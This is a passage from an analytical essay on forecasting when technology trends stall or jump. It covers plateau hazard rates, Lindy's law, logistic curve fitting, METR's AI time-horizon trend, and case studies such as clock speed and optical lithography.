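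The formula also applies only to costs. Farmer and Lafond suspect that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does.

### A hazard rate from plateaus

AI Impacts offers the nearest thing to a count of stalls, in the list of plateaus that Jeffrey Heninger compiled in 2023. Its eleven series show 18 plateaus in about 460 years of progress, which implies a hazard rate of 3.9% a year. At that rate, the chance that a running trend stalls within five years is

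$$1 - (1 - 0.039)^5 \approx 18\%$$

The result depends heavily on the definition of a stall. In two of the 18 plateaus, the energy of particle accelerators kept rising, but more slowly. Three others lasted only five years each, two in the efficiency of steam power plants and one in the performance of optical fibre. The table shows the results under stricter definitions, with any flat or slow period that no longer counts as a stall treated as part of a continuing trend.

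| What counts as a stall | Stalls | Years at risk | Hazard rate | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 plateaus | 18 | 460 | 3.9% a year | 18% |
| Excluding the two accelerator slowdowns | 16 | 485 | 3.3% a year | 15% |
| Also lasting at least 10 years | 13 | 500 | 2.6% a year | 12% |
| Also lasting at least 20 years | 7 | 584 | 1.2% a year | 6% |

The last row is probably a little low, because the steam-plant series ends in 1970 after ten flat years and the plateau may have lasted another decade or more.

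Eighteen events are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the eleven series were a random sample, the 95% range around the figure of 3.9% a year would be roughly 2.3% to 6.2%.

The series are not a random sample, and the biases run in both directions. Heninger presented them as examples of progress stopping, which pushes the plateau rate up. Eight of the eleven come from AI Impacts' own study of sudden jumps in technology, but the list omits about 30 other trends from that study. Counting plateaus in those too would be an easy improvement. But each series covers at least 25 years, so trends that stalled early were unlikely to be included, which pushes the rate down. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

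Most of the plateaus ended. Eleven series had 23 periods of progress between them, so progress must have restarted about a dozen times. The land speed record had flat periods of 12, 24 and 27 years during the twentieth century. The longest bridge span did not increase for 45 years after 1937, then grew again. A stall like that ruins a 20-year forecast even if progress later resumes.

Shorter flat periods may be a normal part of progress. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes progress as a series of steps separated by waits. It compares this model with eight others, including Moore's law, on 25 technologies in six markets, with an average of about 32 years of data per technology. Every market had at least one technology for which Moore's law did not hold. Waits also got longer and steps smaller as the number of competitors grew. A forecaster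 who sees three flat years may therefore be looking at an ordinary wait, and would need to compare its length with that of earlier waits before calling it a stall.

### Rates for almost every patented technology

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, by Singh, Triulzi and Magee, covers far more technologies than the cost records or the plateau list because it uses patents, which exist whether or not anyone tracked a technology's performance.

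US patents issued up to 2015 belonged to categories in both an American and an international classification system. Singh and colleagues treated each group of patents that shared an American category and an international category as a possible technology, and kept the 1,757 groups with at least 100 patents. These groups contain 97% of the roughly five million patents issued between 1976 and 2015.

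They then measured each patent's centrality, which is how often it lies on a path of citations between other patents. Older patents and those in busy fields have more citations for reasons unrelated to progress. To correct for this, the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 versions of the network with shuffled citations. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1.

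Finally, they converted the average score for each technology into a yearly rate of improvement, using the relationship found in 30 technologies with measured rates. An increase of 0.1 in the average score nearly doubles the estimate. These are some of the results:

| Technology | Estimated improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Candles | 2.8% a year | 25 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% a year | 10 years |
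| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% a year | 5 years |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% a year | 1.6 years |
| Network management software | 228.8% a year | 4 months |

About 83% of the technologies improve by less than 25% a year. Only 201 of the 1,757, or 11%, improve faster than 36.5% a year, the researchers' figure for computer chips under Moore's law. More than half of those 201 are in computing and communications. A forecaster who uses Moore's law as the standard comparison is therefore treating one of the fastest-improving technologies as typical.

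The highest estimated improvement rates, those for software, are the least certain because they rely on a relationship fitted mostly to other kinds of technology. In an earlier test on the 30 measured technologies, patent centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. Even with a correlation that strong, individual estimates can be far off.

The estimates cover nearly all patented technologies, but they cannot be used to count stalls because they give each technology a constant rate of improvement. The estimate for semiconductor devices is 42.6% a year, although the patents extend more than a decade past the point where clock speed stalled. The requirement of 100 patents also excludes more than 11,000 smaller overlaps. Some of these may be new technologies, and others may be ideas that inventors soon abandoned. A researcher looking for early stalls would want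 to search among the abandoned ideas.

### Sudden jumps

A forecast can also fail because progress jumps ahead of the trend. AI Impacts searched 38 trends for such jumps and found ten events that each brought more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure (Grace, 2020). Another five clear cases each brought between ten and 100 years of progress.

The first nuclear weapons are the most extreme example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. In 1945 they jumped to about 4,500 times as powerful, because of a new physical process and a huge increase in spending.

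Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. In 1903 the first powered aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then improved steadily in both speed and range. The first to cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped, but a forecaster who had followed aircraft as well as ships could have anticipated the jump.

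Jumps often accompanied a change in the rate of progress. Growth rates changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump is therefore a sign of further rapid progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Progress can also stall for a very long time after a burst. The height of the world's tallest structure rose from 13 to 146.5 metres during about a century of pyramid building in Egypt, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

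Jumps worth at least a century of progress happened at a rate of about 0.1% a year for each trend, or 0.5% over five years. Even that is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. All the five-year estimates for stalls are at least ten times higher, but this comparison exaggerates how common stalls are relative to jumps, because a plateau needs to last only five to 20 years to count, while a jump has to be worth a century. Jumps worth at least ten years of progress were much more common, averaging more than two per trend, but most occurred in trends too irregular for a clear forecast.

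## What a trend's age and shape can predict

Plateau counts give an average hazard rate for trends of every age. A forecaster studying one trend also knows its age and the shape of its curve so far. Age is evidence that the trend will continue, but it is easy to overstate. The curve's shape gives almost no warning of a stall until growth has visibly slowed.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule that we should expect something of unknown lifespan to last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied it to AI in May 2026. He argues that the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what drives it, but that anyone who treats AI progress as a complete mystery should fall back on Lindy's law. Most people date the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old and should last about another seven. Alexander puts the chance that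 it ends within two years at 22%.

His intuition comes from imagining a geyser with a sign that gives the time of its last eruption. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have had to arrive at the very end of a long wait. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the usual derivation in 1993. Suppose that we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let $a$ be the trend's age. It will last at least $t$ more years if its total life is at least $a+t$, which means that the share already passed is at most $a/(a+t)$. The chance of this is

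$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years, so its chance of stopping in that time is Alexander's 22%. Its chance of stopping within five years is 42%, and its median remaining life is seven years.

Under the formula, a trend's average remaining life is infinite, because the chance of a very long life shrinks too slowly. For example, a seven-year-old trend has a 1% chance of lasting another 693 years. A forecaster can therefore use the formula for probabilities and medians, but not for averages.

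Alexander states the law first as an average and later as a median, which give different predictions. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, works out what follows if the mean further life is proportional to age. If the mean equals the age, the chance of lasting $t$ more years is the square of the fraction above. A seven-year-old trend then has a median further life of 2.9 years and a 40% chance of stopping within two years, compared with 22% under the median version.

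### The lifespans of other trends

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts Gott's arithmetic but objects to how Gott uses it. The formula applies to things we come across at random moments, before we look up their ages. Roughly half of all living dogs are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a 12-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24.

Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department, six of them over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age. The odds were 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, so Gott's rule implied an expected profit of $3,000 for him. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

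Gott's most famous prediction went better. In 1969 he visited the eight-year-old Berlin Wall and gave it an even chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later, as Caves's 2000 paper recounts. One success at even odds is weak evidence for a rule, especially when people remember it because it succeeded.

The chance that a trend of age $a$ lasts another $t$ years is the share of trends that reach age $a+t$ divided by the share that reach age $a$. Caves shows that this equals $a/(a+t)$, as Gott's rule says, only if the share still running is inversely proportional to age, so that half as many trends reach 20 years as reach ten, and half as many reach 40 as reach 20. Such a group has no typical lifespan, and Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best bet only when a forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale.

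Technology trends offer some information about time scales. Lindy's law implies a hazard rate of $1/a$ at age $a$, which is 14% a year at age seven and 4% at age 25. The plateau list suggested an average of 3.9% a year, which would give a seven-year-old trend only an 8% chance of stalling within two years. Part of the gap arises because the list left out most trends that stalled young. But the gap still shows that Lindy's law predicts a fairly high risk of stalling for young trends, although sceptics often criticise it for predicting too low a risk for long-running ones.

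### Why survival is evidence

Lindy's law has a better justification than the random-moment argument. A long record is some evidence that a trend is one of the sturdier ones, and a mixed group of trends shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose 100 trends start together, 50 with a hazard rate of 2% a year and 50 with 10%, and nobody can tell which are which.

| Years since the start | 2% trends still running | 10% trends still running | Average hazard rate | Chance of lasting ten more years |
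|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 6.0% | 58% |
| 10 | 41 | 17 | 4.4% | 68% |
| 20 | 33 | 6 | 3.2% | 74% |
| 40 | 22 | 1 | 2.3% | 80% |

The average hazard rate in this example falls even though no individual trend becomes safer. It falls because the sturdier trends make up half of the trends at the start but 85% of those still running after 20 years.

How much safer an older trend is depends on how much hazard rates differ between trends. If every trend had a hazard rate of 5%, a 20-year-old trend would be no safer than a new one. In the mixed example, the average hazard rate can't fall below 2%, but under Lindy's law it keeps falling towards zero. For Lindy's law to hold, some trends must therefore have hazard rates close to zero.

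A trend can also become more likely to stall as it ages if its progress uses up something limited, as growth in clock speed used up the room to lower voltages. In 2002 clock speed had been rising for 31 years, so Lindy's law implied a 6% chance of a stall within two years, but clock speed stalled around 2004. This doesn't refute the law, since about 6% of such trends should stall that soon, and clock speed is a famous example because it stalled.

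### How selection distorts the evidence from age

People usually notice a trend because it has survived for some time, which undermines the random-moment argument. Suppose nobody asks about a trend until it is five years old. If somebody asks at year seven, the random moment must fall after year five, so the argument applies only to the last two years. The chance that the trend stops within another two years is then $2/(2+2)$, or 50%, instead of 22%.

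The mixed-hazard calculation doesn't have this problem, because it already counts only the trends still running. But a forecaster can't estimate the calculation's hazard rates from a list of survivors.

A forecaster can also easily count survival twice, by treating a trend's 20-year record as a sign that it will continue and then citing other trends that kept going after 20 years. Those other trends add no evidence, because they were chosen for having continued.

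### Choosing the start date

To apply Lindy's law, the analyst has to choose when the trend began, which sets its age. The table compares three possible starting points for AI. Its last column uses METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Start | Reason for choosing it | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Doubling time since then |
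|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest | 14 years | 13% | No data |
| 2019 | OpenAI released GPT-2, the first model in METR's series | 7 years | 22% | 196 days |
| 2024 | The time horizon began growing faster | 2 years | 50% | 89 days |

Each of these dates is defensible, but the chance that the trend ends within two years varies fourfold between them. Alexander also mentions 2017, which would make the trend nine years old and lower the chance to 18%. He gives 2017 as the year of GPT-1, although OpenAI released it in 2018.

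The best starting date depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Alexander's essay applies the law to the time before a trend "changes shape". On that wording, the trend's age counts from the speed-up in 2024, and there is about an even chance of another change by 2028. A forecaster who asks only whether growth will stall can ignore the speed-up and count from 2019 or earlier.

The start date also affects the estimated growth rate. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the time horizon by 13 in two years, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by nearly 300. The seven-year record is evidence for continued growth, but only the last two years are evidence for the faster rate. A forecaster who measures the trend's age from 2019 and its growth rate from 2024 makes the fast growth look older than it is.

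Researchers sometimes have good reasons to start a trend at a recent date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI might speed up AI research, uses the 131-day doubling time since 2023 because researchers were using leading AI systems in their work then. This suits its purpose but leaves only a few years of data. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same data, takes the faster pace seriously but expects it to end in 2026 or 2027. Its author thinks that progress sped up because developers spent more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and that this gain will fade once such training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

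The fast rate also depends on METR's choice of tasks. METR's earlier set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. Revising the set lowered the estimates for some older models and raised those for newer ones, and the doubling time fell to 89 days.

### A bend too small to see

A forecaster might hope to see a stall coming in the curve itself. For a trend that follows a logistic curve, the formula shows how faint the early warning is:

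$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling and $k$ is the early growth rate. The inflection point, $t_0$, is the moment when the curve reaches half its ceiling and its yearly increases start to shrink. The matching exponential is $L e^{k(t-t_0)}$, and dividing the logistic curve by it gives exactly

$$1 - \frac{y}{L}$$

The logistic curve is therefore 1% below the exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it reaches 10%. Its growth rate has fallen by the same proportion at each point.

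A 10% gap would be invisible in most technology data. For example, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes. On a logarithmic graph covering the 13 doublings since 2019, a 10% gap is about a seventh of one doubling.

Some of the errors affect every model alike, so they matter less for the trend than for any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This supports the growth estimate so far but doesn't help detect a ceiling, because an early bend in the trend would also change the doubling time by less than 10%.

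A bend develops quickly once it becomes visible. A logistic curve with an early doubling time of 196 days goes from 10% of its ceiling to half in about 20 months. By then it is 50% below the exponential it first followed.

### Why fitted curves bend too soon

Fitting a logistic curve to early data doesn't reliably reveal the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about what will eventually slow growth. Measurements also contain errors, and growth may not follow a logistic curve.

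A quantity could grow exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then start to slow. Versions with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 would be identical until the quantity reached 0.25. Even with perfect data from before that point, a forecaster could not tell which ceiling applies.

Fitting a logistic curve to a trend often fails even when the true curve is logistic. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated artificial data from a logistic curve, added errors, and refitted the curve as more data arrived. The fit was very poor during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle section. It matched the true curve only when the data began to level off.

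These errors are typically underestimates. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present, which puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. They cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a worldwide total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections. By the time they wrote in 2021, the count was at least ten times that. They suggest usually treating a fitted ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply early on.

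METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its data: growth shows no sign of slowing, and small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is stronger, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling would show no sign of slowing either.

### The Pennsylvania preprint

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's data on 15 record-setting models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The fit puts the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR's own logistic fit, which used data up to early 2025, had put it far in the future.

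The logistic curve fitted the existing data well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR had chosen its curve to minimise errors on a logarithmic scale, while the logistic fit minimised errors in minutes. That method gives a ten-minute error the same weight for GPT-2, whose time horizon was two seconds, as for a model with a three-hour horizon. The shape of the logistic curve therefore depended mainly on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with METR's curve isn't fair and that they tested their own curve only on the data used to fit it.

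They also offer a theory of why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their model, a system's overall ability is roughly the basic language model's ability multiplied by the boost from reasoning, meaning training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Each follows its own logistic curve. Reasoning took off as the basic models were slowing down, which kept the total rising. Their fit put the inflection point at November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning.

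Ge and colleagues prove a more general result for a product of any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last. In between, it keeps rising, but its growth rate drops each time another curve nears its ceiling. Successive technologies can therefore produce a long and fairly smooth rise, as engine generations did for the airspeed record, but the theorem can't show whether another technology is on the way. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, without offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

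The simple logistic curve was soon wrong. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the leading models released closest to June 2025 had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must have been a little over three hours. METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, seven weeks before the preprint, but the preprint's 15 models did not include Opus 4.5. That estimate was too uncertain to rule out a three-hour ceiling by itself.

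Two new models, released by OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the preprint appeared, settled the question. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says they debunked the preprint "in real time", though METR didn't add its measurements of them until 20 February. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, one of the two, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of around 12 hours. This was more than three times the logistic curve's ceiling. METR's revised tasks had raised its estimates for recent models by at most 55%, so the revision can't explain the difference.

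The result was also higher than the long-run exponential predicted. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every 196 days from there would have given about 7 hours by early February, and doubling every 131 days would have given about 9 hours. This comparison is rough because it starts from a single model, but other forecasters' predictions were also too low. On 14 January, a researcher who now works at METR made predictions for all of 2026, and the following month wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the ones about software already looked much too conservative.

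The failure of the three-hour ceiling doesn't rule out a higher one. The two-part model is also harder to test, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model METR had measured by May, had a time horizon above 16 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). The time horizon therefore can't show whether growth slowed after July, although *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes fast progress in November.

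### Equal multiples may not be equally hard

The shape of a curve also depends on its unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results to estimate how hard each task is for AI systems. Difficulty barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

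This could make progress look faster than it was while models were crossing the easy range. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025. Part of the speed-up since 2024 may come from this rise. But the horizon then rose twelvefold in about a year, to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, so it doubled roughly every three months outside the easy range too. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially.

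### Official projections that levelled off too early

Official forecasters have repeatedly expected a trend to level off just after the latest data. Astral Codex Ten's hall of fame includes two examples. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* kept projecting that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates kept showing a slower decline, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace.

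The agency presents its scenarios as the results of particular policies, not as forecasts. This excuses some of the error, since governments later adopted stronger policies, but an unbiased method would not keep missing in the same direction. The misses are also not fully independent, because yearly editions that share the same assumptions may repeat the same mistake.

Predicting an immediate stall usually fails. Suppose a measure doubles every three years and has a 4% chance of stalling in any given year. A forecaster who predicts a stall every year will be wrong about 24 times out of 25. Always predicting continued growth will be right far more often, but a five-year forecast made just before the stall will be about three times too high. Continued growth is the best single guess for any one year, but a forecaster can still give a substantial chance to a stall within the next decade.

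Logistic curves are more useful when the forecaster knows the ceiling from other evidence, as with the share of households that own a refrigerator. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling, but they warn that the rule doesn't help if the ceiling is itself a guess from the early data. Solar power can't supply more electricity than people use, but the early data were so far below that limit that the limit didn't help predict when growth would slow.

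## Causes that separate lasting trends from short ones

A trend's age and shape give little warning of a stall, so forecasters also need to examine what keeps the trend going. The stalls in clock speed, airliner speed, 3D television and fusion suggest five tests that a forecaster can apply before knowing the outcome. The number of independent routes to further progress best separates them from two trends that lasted, transistor density and the cost of solar modules. But six cases can't prove that a test works, and experts have been badly wrong even about limits that seemed to follow from physics.

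### Five tests

One test of whether a trend can last is how many doublings remain before it reaches a known physical limit. Around 1990 the finest lines on chips were about a micron wide, or a thousandth of a millimetre. Silicon atoms are roughly 0.2 nanometres apart, so engineers could halve the width about 12 times before a line was one atom wide. Each halving fits four times as many transistors into the same area, which is two doublings of density. That left room for about 24 doublings, or nearly 50 years at one doubling every two years. Real transistors stop working before that point, but the limit was clearly not close.

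Progress may also need an input that must grow exponentially, such as money or power. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern called Rock's law. At that rate, a $1 billion factory would cost $32 billion 20 years later, and chipmakers can afford it only if their market grows too.

Users have to gain enough from the next doubling to pay for it, and the gain often shrinks. On a 5,600-kilometre flight, roughly London to New York, doubling the speed from 450 to 900 km/h saves about six hours. The next doubling saves three hours and the one after that an hour and a half, while the time spent at airports stays the same.

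A trend is more likely to last if engineers can keep it going in several independent ways. Suppose two routes to progress each have a 30% chance of failing within a decade. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 9%. If the same obstacle would block both, the chance is still 30%, so the second route adds no protection.

Finally, the measure should track what people care about. This mainly determines whether continued growth would matter. Fusion's triple product, for example, can rise without bringing a power plant much closer. A poor match may also shorten a trend, because funders and customers can lose interest once they notice it.

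### Six trends scored

The table scores each trend at a date when its outcome was still unclear. A score of "good" favours continued growth, and "poor" counts against it. The scores are judgements, and another forecaster might score several differently.

| Trend and date | Distance to a physical limit | Growing inputs | Gain from the next doubling | Independent routes | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
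| Airliner speed, 1963 | Poor: drag rises near Mach 1 | Poor: fuel per passenger | Mixed: passengers had not yet had to pay much more for speed | Poor: only supersonic jets | Mixed: ignores time at airports |
| Fusion triple product in tokamaks, 1995 | Good | Poor: cost of larger machines | Mixed: governments paid, but had no electricity to sell | Poor: mostly larger machines | Poor: only one requirement for a plant |
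| Clock speed, 2001 | Poor: chips were nearing the limit of air cooling | Poor: power | Good | Poor: faster transistors and pipelining both added heat | Mixed: longer pipelines did less work per cycle |
| 3D television shipments, 2011 | Poor: fewer than four doublings from the whole television market | Mixed: needed many more programmes | Poor: little sign that buyers would pay for 3D itself | Poor: glasses-free sets were costly or less sharp | Poor: ignores viewing |
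| Solar module cost, 2000 | Good | Poor: production had to keep doubling | Good | Good: better cells, cheaper materials and larger factories | Mixed: ignores installation and storage |
| Transistor density, 2001 | Good | Poor: cost of factories | Good | Mixed: several ideas for new printing methods, none ready | Mixed: more transistors don't speed up every program |

For 3D television, the physical limit is really the size of the market.

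The test for growing inputs can't separate the two groups, because both lasting trends scored poorly on it. A forecaster could revise the test to ask whether each step of progress raises the money for the next. Better chips and cheaper solar modules brought in new customers, whose purchases paid for larger factories, while better tokamaks produced nothing that could be sold. The revised test fits all six cases, but such revisions are easy to find once the outcomes are known.

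The tests for physical limits and for users' gains each have one exception. Tokamaks stalled far from any physical limit, and clock speed stalled although customers wanted more of it. Only the test for independent routes has no exception, and that depends on how the forecaster defines the trend. Fusion as a whole, which also included lasers and stellarators, would have scored well on this test in 1995, yet its energy gain stalled too.

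Some evidence about which chip trends would last was available in 2001. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001), then a senior Intel engineer, told a conference that Moore's law looked safe for another decade but that "fundamental power limitations" would restrict existing approaches to processor design. He had warned that chips on their current path would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). One of his suggested remedies was to put several cores on a chip, which the industry did.

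The heat problem was public knowledge, but a forecaster would still have had to choose between experts on whether engineers would solve it. *Overcoming the Barriers to 10Ghz Processors* (Pohlman, 2001), presented at an industry forum that October, discussed how to get past the same obstacles, and Intel itself was still talking about 10 GHz the following spring.

### A physical limit that moved

The history of printing circuits with light shows how a forecaster can score the physical-limit test with great care and still get it wrong. In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a silicon wafer. The finest line it can print is

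$$R = k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ is the numerical aperture, a measure of the lens's size, and $k_1$ depends on the lens and the light-sensitive coating.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced forecasts of optical lithography's limit back to 1977. Experts then took $k_1$ to be 1, thought that 0.24 microns was the shortest practical wavelength, and believed that the numerical aperture could not usefully exceed 0.167. Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of about 1.44 microns. The experts expected machines using X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

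The aperture limit looked like physics but came largely from the way chipmakers worked. A larger lens prints finer lines, but it also has a shallower depth of focus, which leaves less room for error in the height of the wafer. Depth of focus is $0.5\lambda/NA^2$, and chipmakers wanted it to be three times the line width. With $k_1$ equal to 1, this means

$$\frac{0.5\lambda}{NA^2} = 3\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

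which gives an aperture of 0.5/3, or 0.167. Chipmakers later learned to manage with a depth of focus equal to the line width. That allowed an aperture of 0.5 and cut the limit to 0.48 microns. New lens designs from Nikon and Canon made such large lenses possible, and better coatings and process control reduced $k_1$ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

By 1994 experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns, which implied that optical lithography would lose its lead within three or four years. This estimate was also wrong. According to the trade site Semiconductor Digest, chipmakers used 193-nanometre light, with water between the lens and the wafer, to print lines 45 nanometres wide, about a thirtieth of the limit that experts had calculated in the late 1970s.

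The formula was right, but several of the numbers forecasters put into it described current practice. The leakage that stopped clock speeds from rising is different because its growth rate depends on temperature and constants of nature. A forecaster can therefore check which numbers in a calculated limit engineers could change. This check is easy to apply, but it is drawn from only two cases, so forecasters may not want to rely on it heavily.

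### Checking the tests on other cases

Anyone who writes tests after seeing the outcomes can find some that fit by luck. If a worthless test has an even chance of classifying each of the six trends correctly, it has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. An analyst who considers 20 such tests has a 27% chance of finding at least one perfect match, and flexible scoring makes this more likely.

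A fairer check would use trends that weren't used to write the tests. AI Impacts' list of plateaus includes several, such as the fuel efficiency of tractors, the pulling power of locomotives, bridge spans and the land speed record. Researchers would also need trends outside that list, since it contains only examples of progress stopping. They could pick a random date in each series and gather only documents written before it. Two people who don't know how the series ended would then score the tests separately and estimate the chance of a stall within ten years. If their scores often differed, the tests would be too vague to use.

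Researchers could compare the estimates with a forecast that gives every trend the same chance of stalling. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a stall and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. Suppose 20 of 60 trends stall. Giving each a one-third chance scores 0.222. If the tests classify 20 trends as riskier, of which 12 stall, and 40 as safer, of which 8 stall, forecasts of 60% and 20% score 0.187. An improvement of that size would be useful, although the outcomes of the 20 riskier trends would still be hard to predict.

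The tests would miss some stalls even if they worked well. AI Impacts lists regulation as one possible cause of plateaus, and a forecaster who studied only the technology and its customers could overlook it.

### Sahal's guideposts

The innovation researcher Devendra Sahal argued that a technology develops around a guidepost, which TheoryHub's *technological guidepost* defines as a basic design that sets the direction of later innovation. Engineers improve the design in many small steps, often by making it larger, smaller or more complex. In Sahal's theory, progress stops when they have built the best version of it and resumes when somebody introduces a new basic design.

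Sahal expects an end because an object can't change size indefinitely without changing its form. Frenken and Leydesdorff apply this to airliners in *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010). Douglas enlarged and refined the DC-3's basic design for 20 years, which doubled its speed and multiplied its range and take-off weight by five. Engineers foresaw that propellers would limit its speed and looked for other engines. The Boeing 707, with jet engines and swept wings, became the next guidepost.

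Guideposts are hard to recognise when they appear. Frenken and Leydesdorff compared 143 aircraft by the ratios between six characteristics, such as engine power, wingspan and range. Small differences in these ratios between successive aircraft meant that manufacturers were scaling a shared design. By this measure, the 707 changed Boeing's designs at once, but the industry took about 30 years to converge on a common pattern. Frenken and Leydesdorff class supersonic airliners as failures because they broke with earlier designs and other manufacturers did not follow. In the late 1960s, a forecaster could easily have mistaken Concorde for the next guidepost. *Technological Developments and Factor Substitution in a Complex and Dynamic System* (2010) accepts that researchers can identify guideposts only in hindsight.

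Henderson similarly objects that Sahal's account of limits describes past technologies well, but that lithography repeatedly passed the point at which its basic design should have been exhausted. In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) takes the middle position that barriers to progress are not random, but their timing is very hard to predict. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that sailors needed a clock that kept time on a rolling ship, but the solution depended on good spring steel, which nobody could make easily until the 1740s.

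### Whether a successor will arrive

Denning and Lewis think computing is unusually well suited to exponential growth, and they expect successor technologies to continue the trend. Chips consist of huge numbers of identical parts, and doubling the parts can double the work done. For the trend to continue, faster chips must fit into faster systems, and enough people must buy them to fund the next generation.

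Some AI forecasters accept that sceptics often correctly predict when a particular driver of growth will run out. But they argue more broadly that something unexpected then replaces it, and the quantity people care about keeps growing. On this view, analysing known drivers makes forecasters too pessimistic, because they can see the obstacles but not yet the ways around them. Multicore chips fit the pattern fairly well, since computing power kept rising after clock speed stalled.

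Critics reply that this record may come from cases where a successor arrived. World population growth, for example, peaked in the 1960s, and no new driver has restored the earlier rate. The subsonic jet airliner has had no lasting successor since 1958. The argument also doesn't cover how long the flat stretches last. The plateaus that AI Impacts collected averaged 21 years.

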